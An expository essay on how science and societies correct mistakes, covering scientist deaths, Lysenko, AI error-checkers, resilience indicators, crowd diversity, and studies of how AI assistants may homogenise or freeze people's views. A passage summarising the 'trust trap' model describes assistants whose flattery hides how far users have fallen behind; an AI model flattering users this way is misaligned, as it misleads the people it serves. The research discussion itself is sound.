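The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still doing research. An algorithm matched each recent paper from a dead scientist's laboratory with other articles on closely related topics, and each set counted as a small subfield. The economists compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

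After the scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, and after five years their extra papers offset the collaborators' decline. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of their little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of these authors were new to the subfield rather than old rivals.

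Few of the dead scientists had controlled access to money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judged federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were held back mainly by reluctance to challenge a famous figure. The increase was about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists and 4% after those of the others. It was weaker where the scientist's collaborators held influential positions. These comparisons are correlations, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

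This is good evidence that prominent people can unintentionally keep new ideas out of a field. It is weaker evidence that their deaths correct errors, because the newcomers mostly added new approaches without overturning earlier findings. Still, if leading scientists stopped ageing, fields would lose one source of renewal, just as countries would lose one limit on their rulers.

### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

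Unlike the newcomers in Azoulay's study, Soviet geneticists were not free to publish in their field. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that crops could inherit changes caused by their environment, such as those from chilling seeds. He promised to improve harvests quickly, and Stalin supported him. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his views. Institutes then dismissed geneticists, and schools and universities stopped teaching genetics.

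Lysenko kept his power after Stalin died in 1953. About 300 scientists signed a letter criticising him in 1955, but the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, protected him. After the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, an official commission examined Lysenko's experimental farm and exposed his misleading results. He lost control of the Institute of Genetics in 1965. Soviet biologists could then catch up with foreign research, which the party had been unable to stop.

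In Soviet biology in 1950, a low retraction rate would have reflected censorship, not sound research.

### Finding errors with AI

AI can check thousands of papers without waiting for complaints. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes GPT-5 reported and confirmed 263 (83%). When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, GPT-5 found 60% of them.

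The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. If 83% of the reported mistakes were real and the checker found 60% of the real mistakes across all the papers, the true average would be about 6.5 (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60). At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number reported per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Better detection is unlikely to explain the rise, because the same checker read the papers from every year. Retraction counts are much harder to compare across years, because they can also rise when people look harder for mistakes.

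AI can also find errors in proofs before publication. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool found 26 of 29 known errors in equations and proofs, while a single query to the same underlying model found 16. The tool divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the harder ones. Google also offered it to authors preparing submissions to two computer science conferences. Among those who answered a survey, 12% at one conference and 35% at the other said it had found a significant gap in their theory, but only 56% and 65% considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

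False alarms could overwhelm the people who have to check them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three freely available models flagged clear errors in most of the articles they read, but a spot check found that some of these flags were wrong or trivial. Models also miss errors. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 located only 39% of planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims, even with ten guesses per paper. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so this figure probably understates what AI can do now.

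Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used AI to rerun the code and data behind 4,452 economics articles and reported discrepancies in 3,460 of them or their appendices. A discrepancy can be as small as a misprint, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a finding is false. More worryingly, in 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit from the data changed a published estimate by more than 100%.

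AI may also be adding to the number of papers that need checking. Jayaram and colleagues estimate that submissions to three large AI conferences rose from about 24,000 in 2023 to about 74,000 in 2026, though they can't say how much of the growth is due to AI.

### Whether AI narrows research

A society could become very good at checking papers while studying fewer questions. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. They used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. They suggest that AI draws scientists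 towards topics with plenty of data. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) similarly found that in most fields the five most common topics made up a larger share of AI-based papers than of other papers, by about 20 percentage points.

These comparisons don't show that AI has narrowed science as a whole. AI-based papers made up less than 1% of those Hao and colleagues studied, most of the study period came before chatbots, and scientists may use AI more on topics that were already popular.

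Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before 2022. Health and life sciences also seemed to narrow, mainly because more papers included the same standard text about licences and authors' roles. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) suggests that AI could even widen research by helping scientists work in unfamiliar fields.

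There is therefore little evidence so far that chatbots have narrowed science overall. But Bekkerman and colleagues measured the average difference between pairs of papers, a measure that could easily miss the loss of a small field. A topic that accounts for one paper in 1,000 appears in only about 0.2% of pairs.

### What could be measured every year

Organisations already publish retraction counts every year. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* ranks Jilin University in China first among institutions, with 789 entries. Readers can't tell from such a ranking whether a university has a lot of misconduct or is just large or closely watched.

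Replicating studies with new data is too slow and expensive for annual comparisons between countries. Researchers would need to replicate about 390 papers from each country to reliably detect a difference between replication rates of 45% and 55%. SCORE replicated 164 in total, and its results came out seven years after it began.

Rerunning published analyses is more practical. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams checked 64 recent articles from one journal. When teams started from the authors' final dataset, 58% were fully reproducible, but only 28% were when teams started from the raw data. Researchers could repeat this every year in any field where authors share their data.

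The best annual measure would track whether errors get corrected. Researchers could draw a random sample of papers from each field, run the same AI checker on them, have experts confirm the serious mistakes, and report these to the journals. Two years later, they could calculate the share that the journals had corrected. This would work better for comparing fields than countries, because a Brazilian team may publish in a Dutch-owned journal with American editors, and it would be unclear which country had failed to correct a mistake.

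## Adaptive capacity measured in communities and ecosystems

Adaptive capacity is the ability of a community or system to adjust to change and to learn from it. Much of it stays hidden until a shock such as a drought, and researchers can't create a drought to see how a village would cope. For example, two fishing villages may have the same catch and income for years. If the reef then dies, the village with savings, land and people who know how to farm may switch to farming, while the other goes hungry.

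### Stability and resilience

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes stability from resilience. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and a system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. Resilience is the ability to absorb a disturbance and keep the same relationships between the system's parts. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) uses "engineering resilience" for the speed of return and "ecological resilience" for how much disturbance a system can take before it changes into a different one.

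Holling's main example was the forests of eastern Canada. In most years, fir trees crowd out spruce and birch. When the firs are mature and there is a run of dry years, an insect called the spruce budworm multiplies and kills much of the fir, which leaves room for the other trees. Insect numbers swing wildly, which makes the forest very unstable, but Holling concluded that this instability makes the forest resilient because it helps all the species survive.

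The Great Lakes fisheries had the opposite combination. Fleets took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for long periods, and then the populations suddenly collapsed and didn't recover when fishing eased. Anyone who judged the fisheries by their steady catches would have thought them healthy until shortly before the collapse. A country with little unrest and unchanging policies could be fragile in the same way.

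A community or ecosystem that has survived many shocks can still be vulnerable to a new kind. A small crater lake in Italy kept its low productivity for well over a thousand years while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, in about 171 BC, the Romans built a road that subtly altered the flow of water and changed the whole lake.

Holling compared an ecosystem to a ball rolling in a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. Stability depends on how steep the sides are, and resilience depends on how far the ball can move before it rolls out through the gap. He proposed ways to measure both, but conceded that people would rarely know enough about a real system to use them. So he advised managers to keep their options open, much as economists advise for irreversible choices, and to assume that the future will surprise them.

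### The Adaptive Capacity Wheel

Social scientists have tried to score adaptive capacity before a shock arrives. In *Institutions for Climate Change*, Gupta, Termeer and colleagues developed the Adaptive Capacity Wheel to assess whether institutions, such as laws and policies, help a society adapt to climate change. It has six dimensions and 22 criteria.

| Dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Variety | Several ways of framing the problem; involvement of different people, sectors and levels of government; diverse solutions; redundancy, meaning overlaps and backups |
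| Learning | Trust; improving routines; questioning basic assumptions; discussing doubts openly; institutional memory |
| Room for autonomous change | Continuous access to information; ability to act on plans; ability to improvise |
| Leadership | Visionary; entrepreneurial; collaborative |
| Resources | Authority; staff; money |
| Fair governance | Legitimacy; equity; responsiveness; accountability |

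Researchers study the relevant documents, often interview the people involved, and score each criterion from −2 (the institution hinders adaptation) to +2 (it helps). They average the criteria within each dimension, then average the six dimensions. The Dutch project report *Institutions for Adaptation* presents the Wheel as a way to assess institutions from local to national level. Other researchers used it on flood-prone river islands in Assam, India, and judged the institutions there inadequate overall, though their assessments differed between sites.

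Questioning assumptions and discussing doubts are the criteria most closely related to correcting mistakes, but averaging can hide a failure on both. Suppose an agency scores +2 for trust, routines and memory, but −2 for these two criteria because it punishes staff who doubt its aims. Its average for learning is still 0.4, which counts as slightly positive. If it averages 1.5 on each of the other five dimensions, its overall score is about 1.3, in the highest of the Wheel's five bands. The Wheel shows each criterion in its own coloured segment, so a careful reader would notice the two low scores.

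An institution can have the means to adapt and still do nothing. Grothmann (2013) argues that researchers have almost no systematic methods for assessing "soft" factors such as perceptions and social ties, although people can probably change these faster than they can change an economy. He proposes adding two psychological dimensions to the Adaptive Capacity Wheel: the motivation to adapt and the belief that adapting is possible.

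### Five domains in fishing communities

Another framework, developed largely through research in tropical coastal communities, focuses on people more than institutions. It has five domains: the assets people can draw on in hard times, their flexibility to change strategy, their ability to organise and act together, their ability to recognise change and learn how to respond, and their agency, or power to decide whether to change. Strength in one domain can't fully make up for weakness in another. For example, a fisher with plenty of savings may still be unable to adapt if the law forbids her to fish elsewhere.

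Researchers compared nine indicators of adaptive capacity in Kenyan fishing communities between 2008 and 2012. Community infrastructure improved, and people thought credit was easier to get. But young people, migrants and those who took no part in community decisions seemed least prepared for change. This could make mistakes harder to correct, because the people a failing rule hurts most may have no say in it.

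Michele Barnes and colleagues studied how people in an island community in Papua New Guinea responded to climate change, which was already affecting them. People were more likely to adapt if others in their social networks had done so. Those who felt they had more power were more likely to make modest changes, but seemed less likely to make fundamental ones. One possible reason is that influential people have more to lose from a new system. If so, a sense of power could help a society correct small mistakes but make large ones harder to correct.

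### Testing the scores against real shocks

Researchers have not settled on a common measure of adaptive capacity, so a village could count as adaptable in one study and vulnerable in another even if nothing about it had changed. *Adaptive capacity to climate change* (Siders, 2019) reviews 276 studies, maps which ones cite each other, and describes the field as fragmented. According to *Adapting to Climate Change Together*, in Advanced Science News, progress requires researchers either to find common ground on concepts and methods or to debate them explicitly.

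Few researchers have tested which measures predict what happens after a shock, though this would be the best way to choose between them. Laura Bakkensen and colleagues compared five American indices of disaster resilience and vulnerability with losses in the southeastern United States. Four of the five were related to property damage in the expected way, but only three to deaths. These results are encouraging, but an index that predicts damage may mostly reflect wealth or the quality of buildings rather than learning.

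Adaptive capacity is hard to measure partly because people don't always use it. Research on disasters suggests that their response also depends on their attitude to risk, past experience, attachment to a place, other worries, what they expect from the authorities, and who lives in their household. A rich family that trusts a sea wall may ignore a flood warning that a poorer family acts on.

A stronger test would score many villages before the cyclone season and then compare the recovery of those hit by storms of similar strength. Researchers would also need to record outside aid. If governments send more help to villages with low scores, those villages may recover as quickly as the others, and even a good measure would then seem not to predict recovery.

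### How slow recovery shows up in data

Researchers can also infer a system's condition from its ordinary fluctuations. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) compares the system to a ball in a well. As the system approaches some kinds of tipping point, the sides of the well become shallower, and the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. Researchers call this "critical slowing down" and use its traces in data as early warning signals.

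Suppose x is how far a system is from its normal state, and each deviation is a fraction f of the last one plus a random shock:

xₜ = f × xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Let s be the variance of the shocks, which are independent of each other, and V the long-run variance of x. Multiplying a quantity by f multiplies its variance by f², so

V = f²V + s, which gives V = s/(1 − f²)

As long as f is between 0 and 1, it is also the correlation between one value and the next.

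| f | Long-run variance | Share of a shock that remains after five periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04s | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 1.3s | 3% |
| 0.9 | 5.3s | 59% |

Slow recovery therefore makes fluctuations larger and more persistent. Larger shocks also raise the variance, so a rise in variance alone does not show that recovery has slowed. If f stayed at 0.5 but the variance of the shocks quadrupled, the long-run variance would again be about 5.3 times the original s. For this reason, researchers also look for a rise in the correlation between successive values.

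### Successes, false alarms and missed changes

The clearest successes come from experiments on lakes. The University of Virginia describes one in which researchers gradually added nutrients to a lake and stopped when its fluctuations crossed preset limits. Algae quickly declined, while a large bloom formed in another lake that kept receiving nutrients. The warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* reports on six such experiments, and five produced blooms. At least one indicator warned of the peak in all but one case.

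Published studies probably overstate how reliably early warning signals predict tipping points. Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that applied these signals to real data, of which 67.8% reported success and 3.4% reported failure. But in most cases researchers already knew that a tipping point had occurred and went looking for signs of it, and journals are less likely to publish failures. Gsell (2016) looked at five freshwater ecosystems that had changed suddenly. Some warnings appeared several years ahead, but their reliability varied, and the indicators often gave conflicting results.

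Early warning signals perform much worse in tests that include systems that did not tip. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plankton in nine lakes and found that most indicators did no better than chance. One version of a machine learning model correctly classified 92% of the 44 monthly series that were heading for a critical transition, but only 20% of the 242 that were not. Those rates would produce about 40 correct warnings and 194 false ones, so roughly five in six warnings would be false.

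In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared five beehives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. They scored each indicator on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. With temperatures recorded every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53, the correlation between successive values 0.38, and the average temperature 0.66. Ten hives are too few to give precise scores, but the researchers also simulated a declining colony. In the simulation, the signals took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant, far too long to help a beekeeper.

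Some changes also come without warning. A large shock can push a system out of a well that is still deep. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows mathematically that a system can be close to a tipping point while the quantity researchers measure stays stable until very late. For example, a government could watch unemployment and see nothing unusual while trust in the courts was collapsing.

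### Warning signs in the Pueblo societies

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for early warning signals of five transformations in the American Southwest between about AD 500 and 1300, in which people abandoned old settlements, customs and styles of pottery. Tree rings in surviving timbers show when people cut wood for building. The researchers used yearly construction as an indirect sign of confidence in the existing way of life, and examined the decades before each transformation.

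Fluctuations in tree cutting became larger and more persistent before all but one of the transformations. The exception was the last, when the remaining farmers left the northern part of the region during a severe climatic downturn. In 1,000 sets of randomised data, a rise in persistence this consistent was very rare (P = 0.0038). Bad harvests don't seem to be the whole explanation, because earlier droughts had been as severe without ending the period.

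This is the best evidence in these studies that early warning signals can appear in a society, but it comes from only five cases in one region. Every period ended in a transformation, so researchers could not check for false alarms in societies that lasted. Modern countries have better data, but often too few observations. With 30 yearly observations and a true f of 0.5, the 95% margin of error on an estimate of f would be about 0.3, so researchers would struggle to detect a rise to 0.7.

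Even a reliable signal would not show whether the coming change was good or bad. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) makes this point about students, whose results can become unstable before they improve or before they give up. A society about to abandon a cruel custom might produce the same signal as one about to fall into civil war.

### What carries over to societies

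The statistical signals are too unreliable to serve as a general indicator of correctability, but some ideas from resilience research, such as spare capacity, transfer fairly well. If two bodies can investigate the same department, one can still do so after the government captures the other. Spare capacity is an easy target for budget cuts because it looks wasteful in normal years and its value is hard to demonstrate until something fails.

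Having several centres of decision can help too. Holling describes a laboratory experiment with plant-eating mites and the mites that prey on them. When both could move freely, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the researchers put up barriers that slowed movement, both species persisted, because mites from one place could recolonize another where their species had died out. Similarly, if one country makes a disastrous mistake, people elsewhere can preserve knowledge and practices it has lost. This works only if the countries differ and people can still move or communicate between them.

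Learning also applies to civilizations as an indicator, but societies can learn the wrong thing. For example, a government that studies each protest may learn what people want, or it may learn how to stop the next one sooner.

### Bad systems can be resilient too

A resilient system is not necessarily a good one. Holling noted that people had driven valuable fish to extinction quite easily but found it extremely difficult to eradicate crop pests, which are resilient because they vary so much and spread so readily. A lake full of algae can also be resilient, and may stay full of algae long after people stop polluting it.

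Governments can also be resilient while doing harm. North Korea's regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. A dictator with several overlapping security agencies is harder to overthrow in a coup because the agencies provide spare capacity and more than one centre of decision. Scheffer and colleagues list three forces that hold an existing order in place: elites who benefit from it, people's reluctance to abandon what they have invested in, and pressure to agree with the majority. All three can protect harmful practices as well as useful ones.

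Early warning signals can therefore give false reassurance. If protests in a country always fade within days, f is low and the country looks stable, whether the government dealt with the complaints or the police arrested everyone who made them. Under a government with badly flawed values, slower recovery from protests might be the first sign that correction was becoming possible.

Researchers could avoid some of this confusion by stating what is supposed to survive and measuring people's recovery separately from the regime's. After a famine, for example, they could record how soon people had enough to eat, whether the policy that caused the famine was still in force, and whether the officials responsible still held office.

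## Diversity of views and the effect of AI on it

Pressure to agree with the majority helps hold an existing order in place, and it also makes people's mistakes more alike. People who make different mistakes can often correct each other, but nobody notices a mistake that everyone makes. Fear can make opinions look more uniform than they are. Opinions can also become uniform in a free country if people get their information, and even their wording, from the same source.

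AI language models could become that source. More than a billion people use them every week, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026).

### How different mistakes cancel out

The social scientist Scott Page popularised an equation about group estimates:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the group's average. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and their estimates average 11.

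| Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 25 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 25 | 16 |
| Average | 15 | 14 |

The group's average is off by 1, so its squared error is 1, which equals 15 − 14. The group does much better than its typical member because the low estimate offsets the high ones.

The equation is always true. Each person's error is the difference between her estimate and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, but the cross terms add up to zero across the group because deviations from an average sum to zero. Nobre and Fontanari (2020) point out in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* that the equation holds even if people's estimates are not independent.

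Adding diversity does not always help. If the third person had said 24 instead of 15, diversity would have quadrupled from 14 to 56, but the average individual error would have risen from 15 to 72, and the group's squared error from 1 to 16. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which diversity more than triples and the group's squared error grows more than fortyfold. Changing an estimate usually changes both the average individual error and the diversity, so nobody can tell from diversity alone whether the group has become more accurate.

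*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the equation guarantees only that the group's squared error is no larger than its members' average squared error. Most members can still do better than the group. If the true value is 10 and four people guess 10, 10, 10 and 30, their average is 15, though three of them are exactly right.

Nobre and Fontanari tested whether more diverse groups make more accurate estimates, using guesses from students in São Paulo. The average guess for the length of a paper strip was only 1.8% too low, but the average guess for the number of pages in a 784-page book was 561, or 28% too low, which shows that averaging cannot remove an error that most people share. When they drew thousands of random groups from the students' guesses, a group's diversity was almost useless for predicting its accuracy. The test was narrow because all the groups came from the same pool of science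 and engineering students, so it cannot show whether adding people from other fields, such as librarians, would have improved the estimate for the book.

### Noticing what others miss

Societies tend to correct mistakes when someone notices a problem and persuades others, and rarely by averaging guesses. In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) describes differences in how people think as "distributed error detection". If ten inspectors each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is about 65%, but if they all look in the same places, it is still 10%.

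People who think differently can also help each other when they get stuck. For example, a plan might be poor, fair, good or perfect. One person can turn a poor plan into a fair one and a good plan into a perfect one, but cannot improve a fair plan. Another can only turn a fair plan into a good one. Together they can turn a poor plan into a perfect one, which neither could do alone.

Page and the economist Lu Hong proved that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers will outperform a group of the best ones, a theorem often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used it to argue for more inclusive democracy. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* objects that the conclusion is nearly contained in the assumptions. In the model, nobody makes a solution worse, someone can always improve an imperfect one,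 and a hundred copies of the best problem-solver do no better than one. In a real parliament, members can make a good bill worse or fail to recognise a better one. The theorem is therefore weak evidence for inclusive democracy, though there are other arguments for it.

### How researchers measure diversity

For survey answers, one common measure is the standard deviation, which shows how far answers typically are from the average. Another is entropy:

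H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i. Entropy is zero if everyone agrees and highest if every answer is equally common. The two measures can rank the same countries in opposite orders. Suppose people rate a policy at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100.

| Country | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of people give each rating | 35 | 2.3 |
| Half say 0 and half say 100 | 50 | 1.0 |

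The second country is more diverse by standard deviation but less diverse by entropy. Entropy is more useful for measuring how many different views survive, but it doesn't reflect how far apart they are.

To measure the diversity of texts, researchers usually use a language model to place similar texts close together, then calculate the average distance between pairs, as in the studies of scientific papers. This distance mixes subject, opinion and style. Two essays against the death penalty, one about court procedure and the other about the Gospels, may be farther apart than an essay for it and an essay against it.

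None of these measures shows whether people reached their views independently. Thirty newspapers may print very different articles based on one mistaken press release, while ten laboratories may report nearly the same measurement because they all measured correctly. The laboratories provide much better evidence, even though their reports vary less.

Independence matters a great deal in large groups. If people's errors are equally large on average, unbiased, and have a correlation of r with each other, then the average of N people is as accurate as the average of

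N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 people are worth about nine independent ones, and even a million are worth fewer than ten. If people consult the same AI system, and its mistakes make theirs more alike, r will rise, although their answers may still be in different words.

### When people and AI treat each other's views as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, models how a shared AI system could make a population certain of something false. In the model, an AI system and a group of people all try to estimate the same number, and everyone keeps taking measurements with random errors. The people never talk to each other, but the AI system combines their beliefs and they take its answer into account.

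The problem is double counting. A person tells the AI system what she thinks, and it bases its answer partly on that. She treats the answer as fresh evidence and becomes more confident, though she may have learned nothing. The AI system then treats her increased confidence as fresh evidence too.

How fast this happens depends on trust. A trust level of 0.1 means treating a belief backed by ten measurements as if it were backed by one. Let λ₁ be the AI system's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI system. If every person's confidence is q, the AI system gains (N − 1)λ₁q from them, and each person then gains λ₂ times that amount. In one round trip, the old evidence is therefore multiplied by

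(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this product is below 1, the recycled evidence fades and new measurements lead people to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so people become certain of an estimate based mainly on their earliest measurements, including any errors in them. With 101 agents, trust levels of 0.1 in each direction give 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cause this lock-in.

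The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a "false" belief here is any belief that is not exactly right. If each person's measurements are typically off by 10 in a random direction, the average of 100 of them is typically off by only about 1. The more serious problem is that people this confident will hardly respond to new evidence. The error could also be much larger if the AI system started with a bias, or if everyone's measurements were wrong in the same direction.

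The threshold also depends on the AI system counting every user as a separate source. If it gave all 100 people the combined weight of one source, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows. They also leave out fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems gain from sources other than people, both of which could break the loop.

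### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read and summarised everyone's opinions. The simulated people thought the authority was an expert and revised their opinions after consulting it.

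On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the 0-to-1 scale. On one topic, they began in two opposing camps averaging about 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were near 0.9. Simple averaging would have left the group near the middle, so the way the language model summarised, revised or rated opinions must have pushed it to one side. Real people differ from each other more than copies of one model do, and they encounter new evidence, which the simulated people did not.

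Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under broader ones. Their main measure of diversity depends on the typical size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity would be 1 if that branch were usually the whole tree, and 0.5 if it usually contained 1,000 concepts.

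The study focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The diversity of all concepts together fell for both models.

They then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer model version. If models learn from people and feed their views back to them, diversity might start falling faster after each switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates. Results on the other measures were mostly similar for two of the switches but unclear for the third. Among the most active 1% of users, the switches were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

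This is weak evidence for the feedback loop. A new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides what it learned from recent users. If it wrote better code or refused more political questions, people might change what they asked about. The method can rule out influences that change gradually, but not other effects of the switch itself. It also measures the topics people raised, not their beliefs, which can change even while they keep asking about the same topic.

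Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments. A company could give some users a model trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical model trained without those conversations, then survey both groups' opinions.

### When an assistant holds people to their old values

A personal AI assistant could slow changes in people's values without making people more alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, models a society in which the right values for its circumstances keep changing and people try to keep up. Their assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what they used to believe.

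In the simplest version, with one person and a steady change in the right values, she ends up behind by

(a + l) / (l × w) × drift

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull, l is how fast it updates its picture of her, w is how fast she learns from the world, and drift is how far the right values move in each step.

If a = 0.1, l = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the assistant's picture of her is ten steps out of date, because it closes only a tenth of the gap at each step. It pulls her back by a tenth of that lag, which is one step's drift. To keep pace, she has to learn enough at each step to cover two steps' drift, one for the change in the right values and one to offset the pull. Since she closes only 5% of the gap between her values and the right ones at each step, that gap must be 40 times the drift per step. With no pull, it would be 20 times.

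The person is delayed but not permanently locked in, because she keeps moving as fast as the right values do. When the right values changed suddenly in a 150-step simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, people with strongly aligned assistants were still far behind at the end. But the equations for one person imply that she would eventually catch up. With the same learning rates, about 6% of the gap would remain after 120 steps if the pull were 0.1, and about 37% if it were 0.5.

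The delay could grow if institutions also follow public opinion. In an extended version of the model where institutions respond to opinion at a rate of 0.05, society's norms would change at half the speed of the outside pressures on them if assistants had no pull. With a pull of 0.1, norms would change at only a third of the speed of those pressures. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

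People in the model may not notice that they are falling behind. They use an assistant less when its values differ from their own, but not when its values differ from the right ones. If a person and her assistant fall behind together, the assistant still seems trustworthy. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". With the model's default settings and steady drift, the gap between the two is so small that she would use the assistant more than 99% of the time. A stronger pull would leave her further behind without widening that gap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides differences she might otherwise have noticed.

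The proposed remedy is an adaptive assistant that pulls a person less when her values are far from the right ones and restores its pull once she has caught up. In simulations, the assistant also had to update its picture of her faster, because otherwise it kept a record of her old values and later pulled her back towards them.

An adaptive assistant would need a way to identify the right values. The model assumes that these values exist, that they change, and that people benefit from changing with them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights. If a country turned against a minority, people who remained tolerant would count as poorly adapted, and the remedy would weaken the assistants that were helping them resist. Whoever defined the right values could also steer everyone who used an assistant.

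A safer partial remedy is to have the assistant always update its picture of the person faster, which doesn't require anyone to define the right values. In the example, raising l from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the lag from 40 times the drift to 24 times.

The two models require different indicators. A shared AI system that made everyone agree would reduce the spread of survey answers. Personal assistants that kept everyone loyal to their old views might leave the spread unchanged, so a country could look diverse and healthy even though hardly anyone was changing their mind. Researchers could detect this by interviewing the same people every few years. Personalised assistants could also make people more alike if their developers built the same values into all of them, a possibility Tomašev and colleagues explore in another extension of the model.

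### Whether AI makes people's writing more alike

Several studies have found that AI use makes people's writing more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who could see AI-generated ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more similar to each other. It also describes a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that AI use made writing more uniform and less complex but did not change its core content.

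Political writing matters more for correcting mistakes, because officials and other voters use it to learn what people want. In the main experiment of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating of the issue. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

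About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. On 22 of the attributes, ratings varied less across the AI-assisted paragraphs. This was partly because AI changed weak writing most, making hesitant writers sound almost as confident as everyone else. That could help people whose bad writing would otherwise lead officials to ignore them.

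But the AI-assisted writers also seemed more extreme in their opinions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and less angry, by 3.7 points. An official who read thousands of such letters might think the public was more divided than it was, and miss how upset people were about a particular failure. Warning writers about these effects did not reduce their preference for the AI versions, and telling the AI to preserve their position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Röttger and colleagues had more success with a system trained to select less distorted versions, but writers were less willing to accept those versions.

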